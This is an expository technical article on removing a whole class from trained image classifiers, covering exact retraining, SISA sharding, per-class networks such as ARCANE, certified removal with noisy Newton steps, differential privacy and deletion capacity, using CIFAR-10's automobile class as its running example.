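# Removing a Whole Class from a Trained Classifier: Exact Retraining, Approximate Methods and Their Guarantees

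## What it means to remove a class from a trained classifier

Class unlearning removes one class from a trained classifier, along with whatever the classifier learned from that class's examples. It is part of machine unlearning, which studies how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The classifiers are mostly neural networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes. The class to be removed is the *forget class*, and the classes the model should still recognise are the *retain classes*.

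The most obvious reason to remove a class is that it represents a person. A face recognition system may have one class per person, so when someone withdraws consent, all their photographs are in the same class. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) start from this case in *Machine Unlearning*. They assume that one person owns all the training data of a class, and one of their test sets contains 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each. Many such requests are based on privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. There are also reasons unrelated to consent. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, list outdated, low-quality and biased data alongside private data. A label may also turn out to be faulty, or an operator may decide that the system should never have been able to recognise a certain thing.

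In most experiments, the classes are everyday categories rather than people. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and another 10,000 for testing. The running example here is the removal of "automobile" from a classifier trained on these images. Nobody's privacy depends on it, but the example is useful because automobiles look similar to trucks. The two classes still do not overlap, since "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups.

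### From pixels to probabilities

A neural classifier works in two stages. The body of the network, many layers deep, turns an image x into a vector of numbers φ(x), its *features*. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in unlearning experiments, there are 512 of them. The last layer, the *classification head*, then turns the features into one score per class. The score of class k is its *logit*:

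z_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Here w_k is the weight vector for class k, and b_k is the class's bias, a single number. The product w_k · φ(x) is large when the features of the image point in the direction of w_k. The bias shifts the class's score by the same amount for every image.

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The classifier assigns each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest. These probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of one class raises the total probability of the others.

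Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y(x) for an image x with correct label y. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and large when that probability is very small. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. After many passes through the data, the network labels nearly all its training images correctly.

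### Why deleting the files leaves the model as it was

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and only 513 of them, a 512-entry weight vector and one bias, belong specifically to the class "automobile". Removing the class is difficult because training on automobile pictures also changes the weights that all classes share.

Training on an image of one class also changes the weights for the other classes, even within the head. Zheng and colleagues derive that the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class, where p_k is the probability the network gives class k. Suppose the network gives a photograph of an SUV a probability of 0.70 for automobile, 0.25 for truck and 0.05 for the other eight classes together. With learning rate η, one update on this image raises the automobile bias by 0.30η and lowers the truck bias by 0.25η.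 The weight vectors move in the same proportions along the image's feature vector φ(x), the automobile vector towards it and the truck vector away from it. The weights for "truck" now depend on a picture of an automobile, and so, very slightly, do the weights for "frog". The error signal also changes the earlier layers, which compute the features that all ten classes share. Baumhauer and colleagues note that, for many popular learning algorithms, every training point potentially affects every parameter.

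Subtracting the updates that came from automobile images would not remove their full influence from a trained classifier. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that training is incremental, with each update starting from the weights that previous updates left behind. An automobile in the first batch therefore changes the gradients of every later batch, including batches that contain no automobiles. In the dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) trained networks for class removal in batches of 128 images for at least 101 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, that puts about 13 automobiles in an average batch, and each automobile image takes part in more than a hundred updates.

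Deleting the 5,000 automobile files thus does nothing to the finished model. It only limits what a later training run can use. That later run supplies the usual standard of comparison, and a few symbols make it precise:

- D is the full training set, and y_f is the forget class.
- D_f, the *forget set*, contains every example in D whose label is y_f. In the running case it has 5,000 images.
- D_r, the *retain set*, is the rest of D, here 45,000 images.
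- M_o = A(D) is the *original model*, which the training algorithm A produces from all the data.
- M_r = A(D_r) is the *retrained model*, which A produces from the retain set alone, starting again from fresh random weights.

An unlearning method usually modifies M_o using less computation than retraining would take. The resulting unlearned model, M_u, is meant to resemble M_r.

Training also starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same 45,000 images end with different weights. This means there is no single model "without automobiles" that M_u could equal. It is better to think of M_r as a draw from a distribution of possible models, so a careful definition of unlearning has to compare distributions.

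### A whole class and a scatter of examples

Much of the work on unlearning concerns scattered examples, such as the records of a few users spread over all the classes. Removing a whole class is a different problem from removing a larger batch of these, because a model retrained without the class behaves very differently from one retrained without scattered examples.

In the scattered case, where the removed images come from all classes, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images (5,000, as many as one class holds) and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The retrained model still labelled 94.49% of the removed images correctly, against 94.33% of the test images. We should expect this, because the removed images come from the same distribution as the test images and the model trained on neither. Roughly 4,500 automobiles remained in the training data, enough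 to teach the class. The model labelled 100% of the retained training images correctly, so removing an image takes away the extra familiarity that comes from training on it. A membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, did no better than chance at telling the removed images from test images. Removing half the training set gave similar but slightly lower accuracy, with 92.09% of the removed images and 91.85% of the test images labelled correctly.

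Now take away a class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, did this with the same network and dataset, averaging over the choice of forget class. *Forget accuracy*, the share of forget-class images that the model labels correctly, fell from 94.42% in the original model to zero in the retrained one. *Retain accuracy*, the same share for the retain classes, hardly moved, from 94.74% to 94.83%. (These are evidently accuracies on test images, since such a network gets practically all its training images right.)

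The zero follows from the set-up. In Baumhauer and colleagues' formal account, the retrained model has no output for the removed class. Its head has nine rows instead of the original ten, so it cannot answer "automobile". Some experimenters keep the tenth output, but the result is much the same because no training image is labelled "automobile". According to the gradient that Zheng and colleagues derive, each ordinary training step therefore lowers that output's bias.

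The same accuracy on the forget set can therefore indicate success when scattered images are removed and failure when a whole class is removed. A model retrained without 5,000 scattered images would still get about 94% of them right, so a method that leaves the model wrong on all of them has failed badly. A model that still gets 94% of a class's images right after unlearning has not forgotten the class. Class removal also applies to images outside the forget set. The unlearned model should treat an automobile photographed next year as the retrained model would, even though that picture was never in D.

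A model retrained without a class must still assign images of that class to one of the remaining classes, and its choices are far from random. In the experiment by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, a ResNet-18 retrained without automobiles tended to label them as trucks. The features of automobile and truck test images formed separate clusters in the original model but merged in the retrained model, which had not been trained to tell them apart. A model can also reach a forget accuracy of zero in many other ways, such as by spreading the automobiles evenly over the nine remaining classes, which the retrained model does not do.

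### Strong and weak unlearning

Baumhauer and colleagues give two answers to the question of how much of the retrained model an unlearned model should reproduce. A good deal of the field's vocabulary comes from these answers.

*Strong unlearning* concerns the model itself. An unlearning procedure U meets this definition if the random model U(A(D)) has the same distribution as the random model A(D_r). In practice, this is a distribution over the model's parameters, of which a ResNet-18 has 11 million. Someone who reads the weights will therefore find no evidence that the forget class was ever in the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly define unlearning for individual data points as equality between two distributions of models. A procedure with this property is *exact unlearning*, and retraining from scratch satisfies it trivially.

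*Weak unlearning* applies only to the model's outputs. A procedure meets the definition if, for a randomly drawn input, the unlearned model's logits (nine numbers in the running case) have the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the forget class. The unlearned model's weights may still contain information about that class.

Strong unlearning implies weak unlearning, because models with the same distribution of parameters must have the same distribution of outputs. The reverse is not true, as an example from Baumhauer and colleagues shows. A company trains a new model without the deleted data, stores it in one package with the old model, and lets only the new one answer queries. The package meets the weak definition because its outputs are exactly right, but it still contains the entire old model. They conclude that the weak definition is suitable only when used in good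 faith.

The weak definition has a second gap because, read literally, it pools the outputs over all inputs. A procedure could in principle satisfy it by producing the right overall mixture of logits while assigning them to the wrong images. The paper's experiments are stricter than the definition, since they compare outputs class by class.

*Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers* aims only for weak unlearning, which concerns a model's outputs rather than its parameters. The paper argues that nobody understands well enough how a neural network represents what it has learned, so strong unlearning may be out of reach for now without retraining. Strong unlearning would also be hard to check, because parameters are a far larger space to sample than outputs. Even comparing outputs involved training 100 networks on all the data and another 100 without the forget class.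 The paper's own method, linear filtration, recombines the logits through a matrix.

The definition of removal uses distributions because it must account for how likely the training algorithm is to produce a given model from the retain set. Requiring only a model that *could have been* obtained without the deleted data is too weak, as Baumhauer and colleagues show. A computer stores parameters with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible models, and anyone could arrive at any of them by guessing, without looking at any data. Even the original model would therefore meet the weaker requirement.

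Researchers disagree about how closely the result must match a retrained model and what evidence is needed to show that it does. Some accept only retraining, either of the whole model or of the parts that the forget set affected. Others accept *approximate unlearning*, which is any procedure that takes less computation than retraining and aims to produce a similar model, but only if there is a proven bound on how far the result can be distinguished from the retrained model. Approximate unlearning with such a bound is called *certified removal*. A larger group adjusts the original model's weights and relies on experiments to show that the class is gone. Others argue that, for some purposes, it is enough to block the label at the output and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

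## The view that only retraining counts

According to the strictest view, a class has been removed only if none of its images played any part in producing the model. To remove "automobile" from a CIFAR-10 classifier, an operator would have to discard the original model, or at least every component that automobile images influenced, and train again on the other 45,000 images.

The main argument for this view is that the guarantee follows from the procedure. Retraining starts from scratch and uses only the retain set, so the finished weights cannot depend on any automobile image, whether or not anyone tests the model. Methods that use less compute start from the original model, where the automobile images may have influenced any weight, so someone has to check whether any of that influence remains. A test can show that the removal failed, but finding no trace of the class doesn't prove that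 it succeeded, because the test may have been too weak.

Bourtoule and colleagues also want a guarantee that people outside the field can understand, and it is easy to explain that the operator trained the model again without a person's data. They reject differential privacy as a substitute. It limits how much any single training example can change the model, usually by adding noise during training. Only a limit of zero would count as unlearning, and a model with that limit could not learn anything.

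### Why the guarantee concerns distributions

In symbols, the equality of distributions that defines exact unlearning means that, for every set B of possible models,

P[U(A(D)) ∈ B] = P[A(D_r) ∈ B]

For example, B could be the set of all networks that label a certain photograph "truck". The left side is the probability of getting such a network by training on everything and then unlearning, and the right side is the probability of getting one by training on the retain set alone.

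The probabilities come from random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and the order of its images. Reusing the original seed doesn't avoid them, because with 5,000 images missing, the same seed produces different batches and the two runs diverge almost at once. Bourtoule and colleagues add that parallel threads can run in a varying order, so even a repeat of the same run may end with different weights. Networks with different training data may also end up with the same weights. Nobody can tell from a single network whether the equation holds, so a proof has to be about the procedure that produced the network.

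### How SISA avoids retraining everything

Retraining a whole network is wasteful if only a few images have to go. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to limit in advance how far the influence of any image can spread. With ten shards on CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. The program splits the 50,000 training images at random into ten *shards* of 5,000.
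2. It trains a separate network on each shard. The networks exchange no gradients, so an image can influence only the network of its own shard.
3. It divides each shard into *slices*. Each network trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the program saves a *checkpoint* of the weights before each new slice comes in.
4. To label a new image, all ten networks predict a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

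To delete one image, the operator finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before training on that slice began, and resumes training without the image. The other nine networks stay as they are because they were not trained on the image. The voting rule is fixed and does not depend on the data. The whole ensemble therefore has the same distribution as a SISA ensemble trained without the image from the start. The comparison is with another SISA ensemble, which may be less accurate than a single network trained on all the data.

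Sharding speeds up a single deletion by a factor of about the number of shards. Slicing speeds it up by a further factor of at most 1.5 on average, because an image is as likely to be in an early slice as in a late one. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

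*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) shows that SISA is exact as long as deletion requests do not depend on the models the operator has released. If people choose what to delete after seeing those models, their choices may be correlated with the random split into shards, and the guarantee can fail. A person who withdraws consent because a face recognition system identified them is making such a request. The paper restores a guarantee for these requests with a modified scheme that selects the shards independently of one another.

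### Why a whole class defeats random shards

SISA saves time when most shards contain none of the deleted images. With ten random shards, each shard holds an average of 500 of the 5,000 automobiles. The chance that a given shard holds none is 0.9 to the power 5,000, or about 10⁻²²⁹, so all ten networks need retraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues derive a formula for the expected number of images to retrain on when K deletions arrive together, with N training images and S shards:

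E[C] = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For N = 50,000, S = 10 and K = 5,000, the result is 45,000 images, the entire retain set. Slicing does not help either. If each shard has 20 slices of 250 images, the first slice contains about 25 automobiles, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in a trillion. In practice, no network has a checkpoint from before it was trained on automobiles, so every network must start again from random weights.

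Using more shards would help, but accuracy would fall sharply. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time while the number of deletions is below about three times the number of shards. For 5,000 deletions, that would take nearly 1,700 shards of about 30 images each, or three images per class. With more than 20 shards, accuracy already fell by over five percentage points even on the simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 shards leave each network about 64 images per class. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five most probable, fell there by 19.45 points, while 39 deletions were handled 1.36 times as fast.

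Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, found that when SISA is used on datasets with unequal class sizes, most of the loss in accuracy falls on the small classes. This matters for face recognition, where a person may have only a few photographs. Baumhauer and colleagues used a collection of 40 people with ten photographs each. Splitting it into ten random shards would give each network one photograph per person on average, and about a third of the networks would have none of a given person. Deleting that person would mean retraining six or seven of the ten networks, which is only a modest saving, and the networks would have had very little from which to learn the face.

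### Giving each class its own part of the system

The obvious remedy is to stop splitting the data at random. Bourtoule and colleagues recommend putting data that people are likely to delete in as few shards as possible. If requests concern whole classes, the operator can put each class in a single shard.

*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) tests this on CIFAR-10, with five classes assigned to each of two shards and the slices filled class by class. A gating network routes each image to one shard's network for labelling. Removing a class took 17.33 seconds on average, compared with 69.86 seconds to retrain one small network on all the remaining data. Accuracy after removal was 70.12% with shards and 75.78% with full retraining. Both figures count the deleted class's test images as errors, and they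 correspond to about 78% and 84% on the nine remaining classes alone.

Mahi and colleagues call this exact unlearning, and they point out that the system no longer labels anything "dog" after that class is removed. It does not meet the strict definition, because the gating network was trained on images of all ten classes and is not retrained. Its weights still depend on the dog pictures, since it learned from them which shard dogs belong to, although Mahi and colleagues argue that it learned only shard numbers and no class labels. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a similar controller for SISA but decided against it, partly because a deletion request might force them to retrain the controller too. In the experiments by Mahi and colleagues, the system took about 38 seconds longer to train with a gate than without one. If the gate accounts for all of that difference, retraining it as well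 would bring the removal time to more than 50 seconds and eliminate most of the saving.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ARCANE*, take the idea furthest and train one network per class. Each network sees only images of its own class and learns to place their features close to a common reference point. In simplified form, the network f_i for class i minimises the average of

‖f_i(x) − r_i‖²

over its training images x, plus a penalty on large weights, where r_i is the reference point. The same squared distance later serves as an anomaly score, which is low for images that resemble the class. If only one network accepts a new image as its own, ARCANE outputs that class. If several accept it, the class with the lowest score wins.

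To remove "automobile" from such a system, the operator deletes the automobile network and trains nothing. The result is exact only if no other component was trained or tuned on automobile images. The other nine networks were not trained on them, and the rule for comparing scores is fixed, not learned. However, Yan and colleagues do not describe how they set the threshold at which a network accepts an image. If an operator tuned the truck network's threshold on images of other classes, including automobiles, that threshold would have to be tuned again without the automobile images.

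The isolation reduces accuracy because the truck network never learns what distinguishes a truck from an automobile. On CIFAR-10, ARCANE reached 89.3% accuracy, slightly below the 90.10% of an ordinary network. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 89.70% to 85.49%. ARCANE also needs one network per class, so a face recognition system for 10,000 people would need 10,000 networks and would have to run all of them on every photograph.

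Yan and colleagues timed ARCANE on the deletion of one image. Retraining times are fractions of the time for full retraining, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST time | ImageNet subset accuracy | ImageNet subset time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 96.13% | 1 | 89.70% | 1 |
| SISA | 93.32% | 1/73 | 82.04% | 1/15 |
| ARCANE, all images | 94.65% | 1/29 | 85.36% | 1/68 |
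| ARCANE, selected images | 93.69% | 1/2891 | 82.70% | 1/204 |

The last row comes from training on only the most informative images, 10% of MNIST and 60% of the ImageNet subset. Much of the MNIST speed-up arises because nine in ten deleted images were never used in training. These times are of little use for judging class removal, which Yan and colleagues did not test. The argument for using ARCANE to remove a class rests on its design, which lets it do so without retraining.

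### What finished weights can prove

An operator who retrains the model can be confident that the class was removed, but the person who asked for the deletion sees only a new model, or perhaps just its answers, and has to trust that the retraining took place.

Handing over the weights would not show whether the operator had retrained the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, base their argument on what they call forging. Suppose an operator logs every training batch and the weights after each update. The remaining data offer so many possible batches that, for each batch containing the deleted image, some others move the weights by almost the same amount. The operator can substitute one of these each time, producing a log that leads to practically the same weights but omits the deleted image. An operator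 who never retrained the model could present this log as evidence of retraining.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for instance by restricting the training process so that forged batches are harder to find. They also leave open whether "training without the data point" is a well-defined criterion. Their argument counts against approximate methods, because having weights close to those of some retrained model does not show what the operator did. It also limits what exact unlearning can offer an outsider, because the guarantee depends on how the model was trained, which an outsider cannot determine from the finished weights.

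Forging should be harder for a whole class than for one image. The gradient derived by Zheng and colleagues implies that an ordinary update on images of other classes always lowers the bias of the automobile output. A batch with many misclassified automobiles raises that bias, so under plain gradient descent no batch from the retain set can reproduce the step. An outsider can also show the model a few automobiles to catch an operator who did nothing. But if the operator has adjusted the weights until automobiles are classified as trucks, the outsider cannot distinguish the result from a retrained model with a few test pictures.

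An early version of the SISA paper asked only for a model that "could have been obtained" without the deleted data. Baumhauer and colleagues rejected this wording because guessed weights would satisfy it. They suggest adding "with reasonable likelihood", and they recommend reading any definition as a company might if it acts only because the law requires it. The later version requires two distributions to be equal, which closes the loophole in theory. But an auditor with one file of weights has a single draw from one distribution, which is not enough to check that the two are equal.

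Verification therefore has to concern the process. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest operator and propose that regulators audit the code. An audit can establish that the program implements SISA correctly, but the regulator must still check whether the operator ran that program, and on which data. Bourtoule and colleagues also point to methods from other fields for verifying someone else's computation. A proof of retraining would have to cover every update, about 35,000 if a ResNet-18 makes 101 passes over the retain set in batches of 128. It would also have to fix the dataset in advance and show that it contained no copies of the deleted images under other labels.

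Baumhauer and colleagues mention another approach, a framework by Sommer and colleagues that uses backdoors. A user secretly marks their own pictures before handing them over, so that a model trained on them responds to the mark in a recognisable way. After the deletion, the user checks whether the response has gone. This doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but it is again a test of behaviour, so it can expose a failed deletion more easily than it can prove a complete one. Letting outsiders compare the old and new models also creates a privacy risk. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that uses both models to infer which examples the operator deleted.

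### How much retraining costs

The usual objection to retraining is that it takes too many resources. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists computation, time and the original training data. An operator who no longer has the retain set cannot retrain at all. How much the computation and time matter depends on the size of the model.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the number of images, so removing one class of ten should save about a tenth. The small network of Mahi and colleagues fits this well, taking 77.79 seconds to train originally and 69.86 to retrain. Even a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 could be retrained in roughly 25 minutes on a graphics card that sustains 10¹³ operations per second. This estimate assumes that processing one image takes about 0.56 billion multiply-add pairs and that training on it takes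 about three times as many. For 101 passes over 45,000 images, that comes to some 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The objection that retraining takes too much compute is weak for the models on which researchers test most class-removal methods, because researchers routinely retrain these models anyway as a baseline.

The largest models of 2025 and 2026 take far more computation to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is several hundred million times the figure for the ResNet-18. The same graphics card would need about 30,000 years. Developers use many thousands of faster chips at once, but no company could repeat such a run each time somebody withdrew consent.

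Between these extremes, the answer depends on how often requests arrive and how long they can wait. An operator who retrains every month on fresh data can leave out the deleted class at the next run for almost no extra cost, though the old model will keep recognising the person until then. SISA's checkpoints add a small storage cost. A ResNet-18 checkpoint is about 45 megabytes, so 20 shards of 50 slices would need about 45 gigabytes. At the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, storing them would cost one to three dollars a month.

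### When training starts from a pretrained network

Instead of starting from random weights, many developers build a classifier by adapting a *backbone*, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. This saves computation and raises accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues used this approach to reduce SISA's weakness on difficult tasks. They adapted a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With ten shards, the accuracy gap between SISA and a single network shrank to about four percentage points, or less than one point for top-5 accuracy.

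Starting from a pretrained backbone also narrows the guarantee. If θ denotes the backbone's weights and A(D; θ) denotes training that starts from them, then removing a class and repeating the training gives A(D_r; θ), with the same θ. This procedure is exact with respect to the operator's own dataset D, but it does not remove the influence of the images that produced θ. For example, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet both have a class of pickup trucks. An operator could delete the pickups from CIFAR-100, retrain every shard as SISA requires, and still have a network whose features developed partly from learning to recognise pickups. Bourtoule and colleagues criticise certified-removal methods for relying on models pretrained on public data, "for which no guarantees are provided". The same criticism applies to their own results with a pretrained network.

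Several later methods presented as exact or complete removal have this limit built into their design. *LegoNet* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) keeps one encoder fixed and retrains only small added modules, known as adapters. *SAFE* (Dukler and colleagues, 2023) also trains adapters on top of a frozen pretrained network, which allows shards about a tenth the size of those in earlier methods without much loss of accuracy. Dukler and colleagues describe the result as complete removal of residual influence. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights. These methods save computation largely by not repeating the most computationally demanding part of training, so the claim of removal covers only the data used in the part they can repeat.

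How much this matters depends on the request. If a company bought a faulty set of labelled images and wants to remove its effects, repeating the later training is enough, provided that the backbone was not trained on those images. If a person wants to be removed from a face recognition system whose backbone was trained on photographs from the web, those photographs may have included their face. Even a network retrained from scratch may compute features that partly separate a class absent from its training data, but with a pretrained backbone those features may come from the class's own images. To extend the guarantee to the backbone, the operator would have to search the pretraining data for the class and train the backbone again without it. An operator with no record of the pretraining data can promise only that the later training did not use the class.

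## The view that a proven bound on the difference is enough

Certified removal relaxes the equality that exact unlearning requires. On this view, some trace of the automobile images may remain in the model, as long as there is a proven limit on how much it can reveal.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it by a limit on the ratio of two probabilities. For every set B of possible models, they require

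e^(−ε) ≤ P[U(A(D)) ∈ B] / P[A(D_r) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0 the two distributions are equal and the removal is exact. A relaxed version adds a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the first bound fails:

P[U(A(D)) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) ∈ B] + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Guo and colleagues state both inequalities for a single removed example and later extend their method to batches.

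Suppose an attacker has the weights and thinks it equally likely that the operator trained on the automobiles and later removed them, or never used them. If δ is negligible, the weights can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to at most 52.5% if ε = 0.1, and 73% if ε = 1. Because B can be any set of models, this limit applies to every test, including membership inference attacks and tests not yet invented. The bound also limits how the model behaves. If 1% of retrained networks would label a certain SUV "frog", then at ε = 1 at most about 2.7% of unlearned networks would.

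Unlearned weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal the removed data, so closeness alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects its own weight, and that weight is exactly zero after training if the example is absent. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

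### A Newton step, masked by noise

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear classifiers, such as a classification head on top of fixed features. It assumes that the loss ℓ is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that training includes a penalty on large weights of strength λ. Together these give the loss a single minimum. With n training examples, the program minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w · x_i, y_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b · w

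Here b is a random vector that the program draws once, before training.

To remove m examples, the operator first computes Δ, the removed examples' share of the gradient at the trained weights w_o:

Δ = mλw_o + Σ ∇ℓ(w_o · x_j, y_j), summing over the removed examples

The gradient of the whole loss is zero at w_o, so without those examples it is −Δ. The operator also computes H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set, which describes how the loss curves around w_o. The update is one step of Newton's method:

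w_u = w_o + H⁻¹Δ

When the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, this step lands exactly on the retrained optimum, so removal is exact even without noise. In logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, the curvature changes along the step, so the result is slightly off. Guo and colleagues measure this error by the gradient that remains on the retain set, which would be zero at the retrained optimum.

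The random vector b is meant to hide the remaining gradient, u, which might reveal something about the removed examples. Weights that leave a gradient u under the noise b are the exact optimum for the noise b − u. If u is short compared with the spread of the noise, b and b − u are almost equally likely draws, so an attacker cannot tell approximate removal from exact retraining with slightly different noise. For Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation has to be about 4.4 times the proven bound on the length of u.

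The operator has to choose the amount of noise before training, and so before any removal request arrives. Each removal adds to the bound on u, and the operator retrains when the total reaches the most that the noise can mask.

### From one example to 5,000

For a batch of m examples, Guo and colleagues prove that

‖u‖ ≤ 4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m))

C is the largest gradient that a single example can have, and γ limits how fast the curvature changes. The bound grows with the square of the batch size m because the operator computes H only once. If the operator removes the examples one at a time and recomputes H each time, the bound grows only in proportion to m.

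The running example shows the effect of the square. It uses a logistic regression that separates trucks from everything else, with λ = 0.01 and features scaled to length at most one, so that C = 1 and γ = 1/4. Removing one of 50,000 images gives a bound of 0.2, while removing all 5,000 automobiles in one batch gives 5.6 million. Leaving the model unchanged would give a smaller bound, since (ignoring b) the gradient −Δ left by the automobiles has length at most 10,000. Removing the automobiles one at a time lowers the bound to about 1,050, but with 512 features the noise vector needed to mask that would have a typical length of about 100,000. The loss gradients of all 50,000 images add up to a length of at most 50,000, so the noise would affect the weights more than the data would.

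These are worst-case figures. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound that the operator computes from the data, and on handwritten digits it was several orders of magnitude lower. They used it on ten classes of scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, with 100,000 images in each class. At ε = 1, their classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, while training took 124 seconds. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The certificate does not cover the network that produced the features, which was pretrained on other images.

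A whole class is ten times that number, but the comparison slightly understates the method's capacity. The LSUN system consists of ten yes-or-no classifiers, so an operator could discard the one for the unwanted class. Each of the other nine would still have around 11,000 images of that class among its negative examples. Guo and colleagues did not test this case. A whole class may also use up the budget faster than scattered images do, because its gradients tend to point the same way, whereas those of a random sample partly cancel.

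### Differential privacy and groups

Differential privacy puts a similar limit on the original training run. Adding or removing any one example can change the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained this way needs no removal step for a single example, since the model is already hard to distinguish from one trained without that example.

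The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Suppose ε = 0.01 per example, which is very strict and limits the ratio to about 1.01. Each further removal can multiply the ratio by 1.01 again, so after 5,000 automobiles the limit is e^50, about 5 × 10²¹. An attacker who started out thinking the odds were one in a billion could end up practically certain. The δ term grows even faster, from δ to 5,000 · e^50 · δ. If δ was 0.00001 for one example, the figure for the class is above 10²⁰, which places no limit on a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1.

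A stricter setting does not solve the problem, because ε = 1 for the whole class would require ε = 0.0002 per example, and the model could then hardly learn the class. Ordinary training usually produces a network that labels a given automobile correctly, and training without automobiles almost never does. Differential privacy for the class would force the probability of a correct label to be close under both kinds of training, so the model would be unable to recognise automobiles even before anyone asked for their removal. Certified removal avoids this conflict because its inequality applies only after the removal step.

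### How many deletions a model can take

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines *deletion capacity* as the largest number of examples, m, that a method can remove while still satisfying the (ε, δ) guarantee and keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable, even if an adversary chooses the examples. The guarantee compares the unlearned model with one trained on the retain set and then put through the same noisy unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. An operator can therefore add the noise at removal time and leave the original training unchanged.

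With differential privacy alone, the capacity is on the order of n/√d for a model with d weights. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for such methods. Sekhari and colleagues reach n/d^(1/4) for convex losses, using a Newton step much like the one above. Their step misses the retrained optimum by a distance proportional to m²/n², so a little noise is enough when m is a small share of n.

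Setting all the unknown constants to one gives a rough idea of the scale for 50,000 images:

| Model | Weights (d) | n/√d | n/d^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no linear classifier | 513 | 2,200 | 10,500 |
| Ten-class classification head | 5,130 | 700 | 5,900 |
| ResNet-18, if the theorem applied | 11 million | 15 | 870 |

By this count, 5,000 automobile images would just fit within the capacity of a classification head. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because the real constants depend on the loss and could easily change it by a factor of ten.

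The definition itself is a bigger obstacle, because Sekhari and colleagues measure the loss on the original data distribution, which still includes the forgotten class. A classifier retrained without automobiles gets every automobile wrong, and automobiles are a tenth of the test images. Under any loss that reflects such errors, even exact retraining would miss the 0.01 target. Deleting a class that holds 10% of the data therefore exceeds the capacity as defined, whatever method the operator uses.

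Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, offer a definition that suits class removal better. They treat the retain set as a sample from the distribution that matters and let the forget set be anything. For losses with a single global minimum, they show that simple methods can then take longer to unlearn one example than retraining would. They propose a form of gradient descent that limits the effect of unusual data during the original training. It can certifiably remove a constant fraction of the dataset, however many weights the model has. But the operator must train this way from the start, and the single-minimum assumption does not hold for deep networks.

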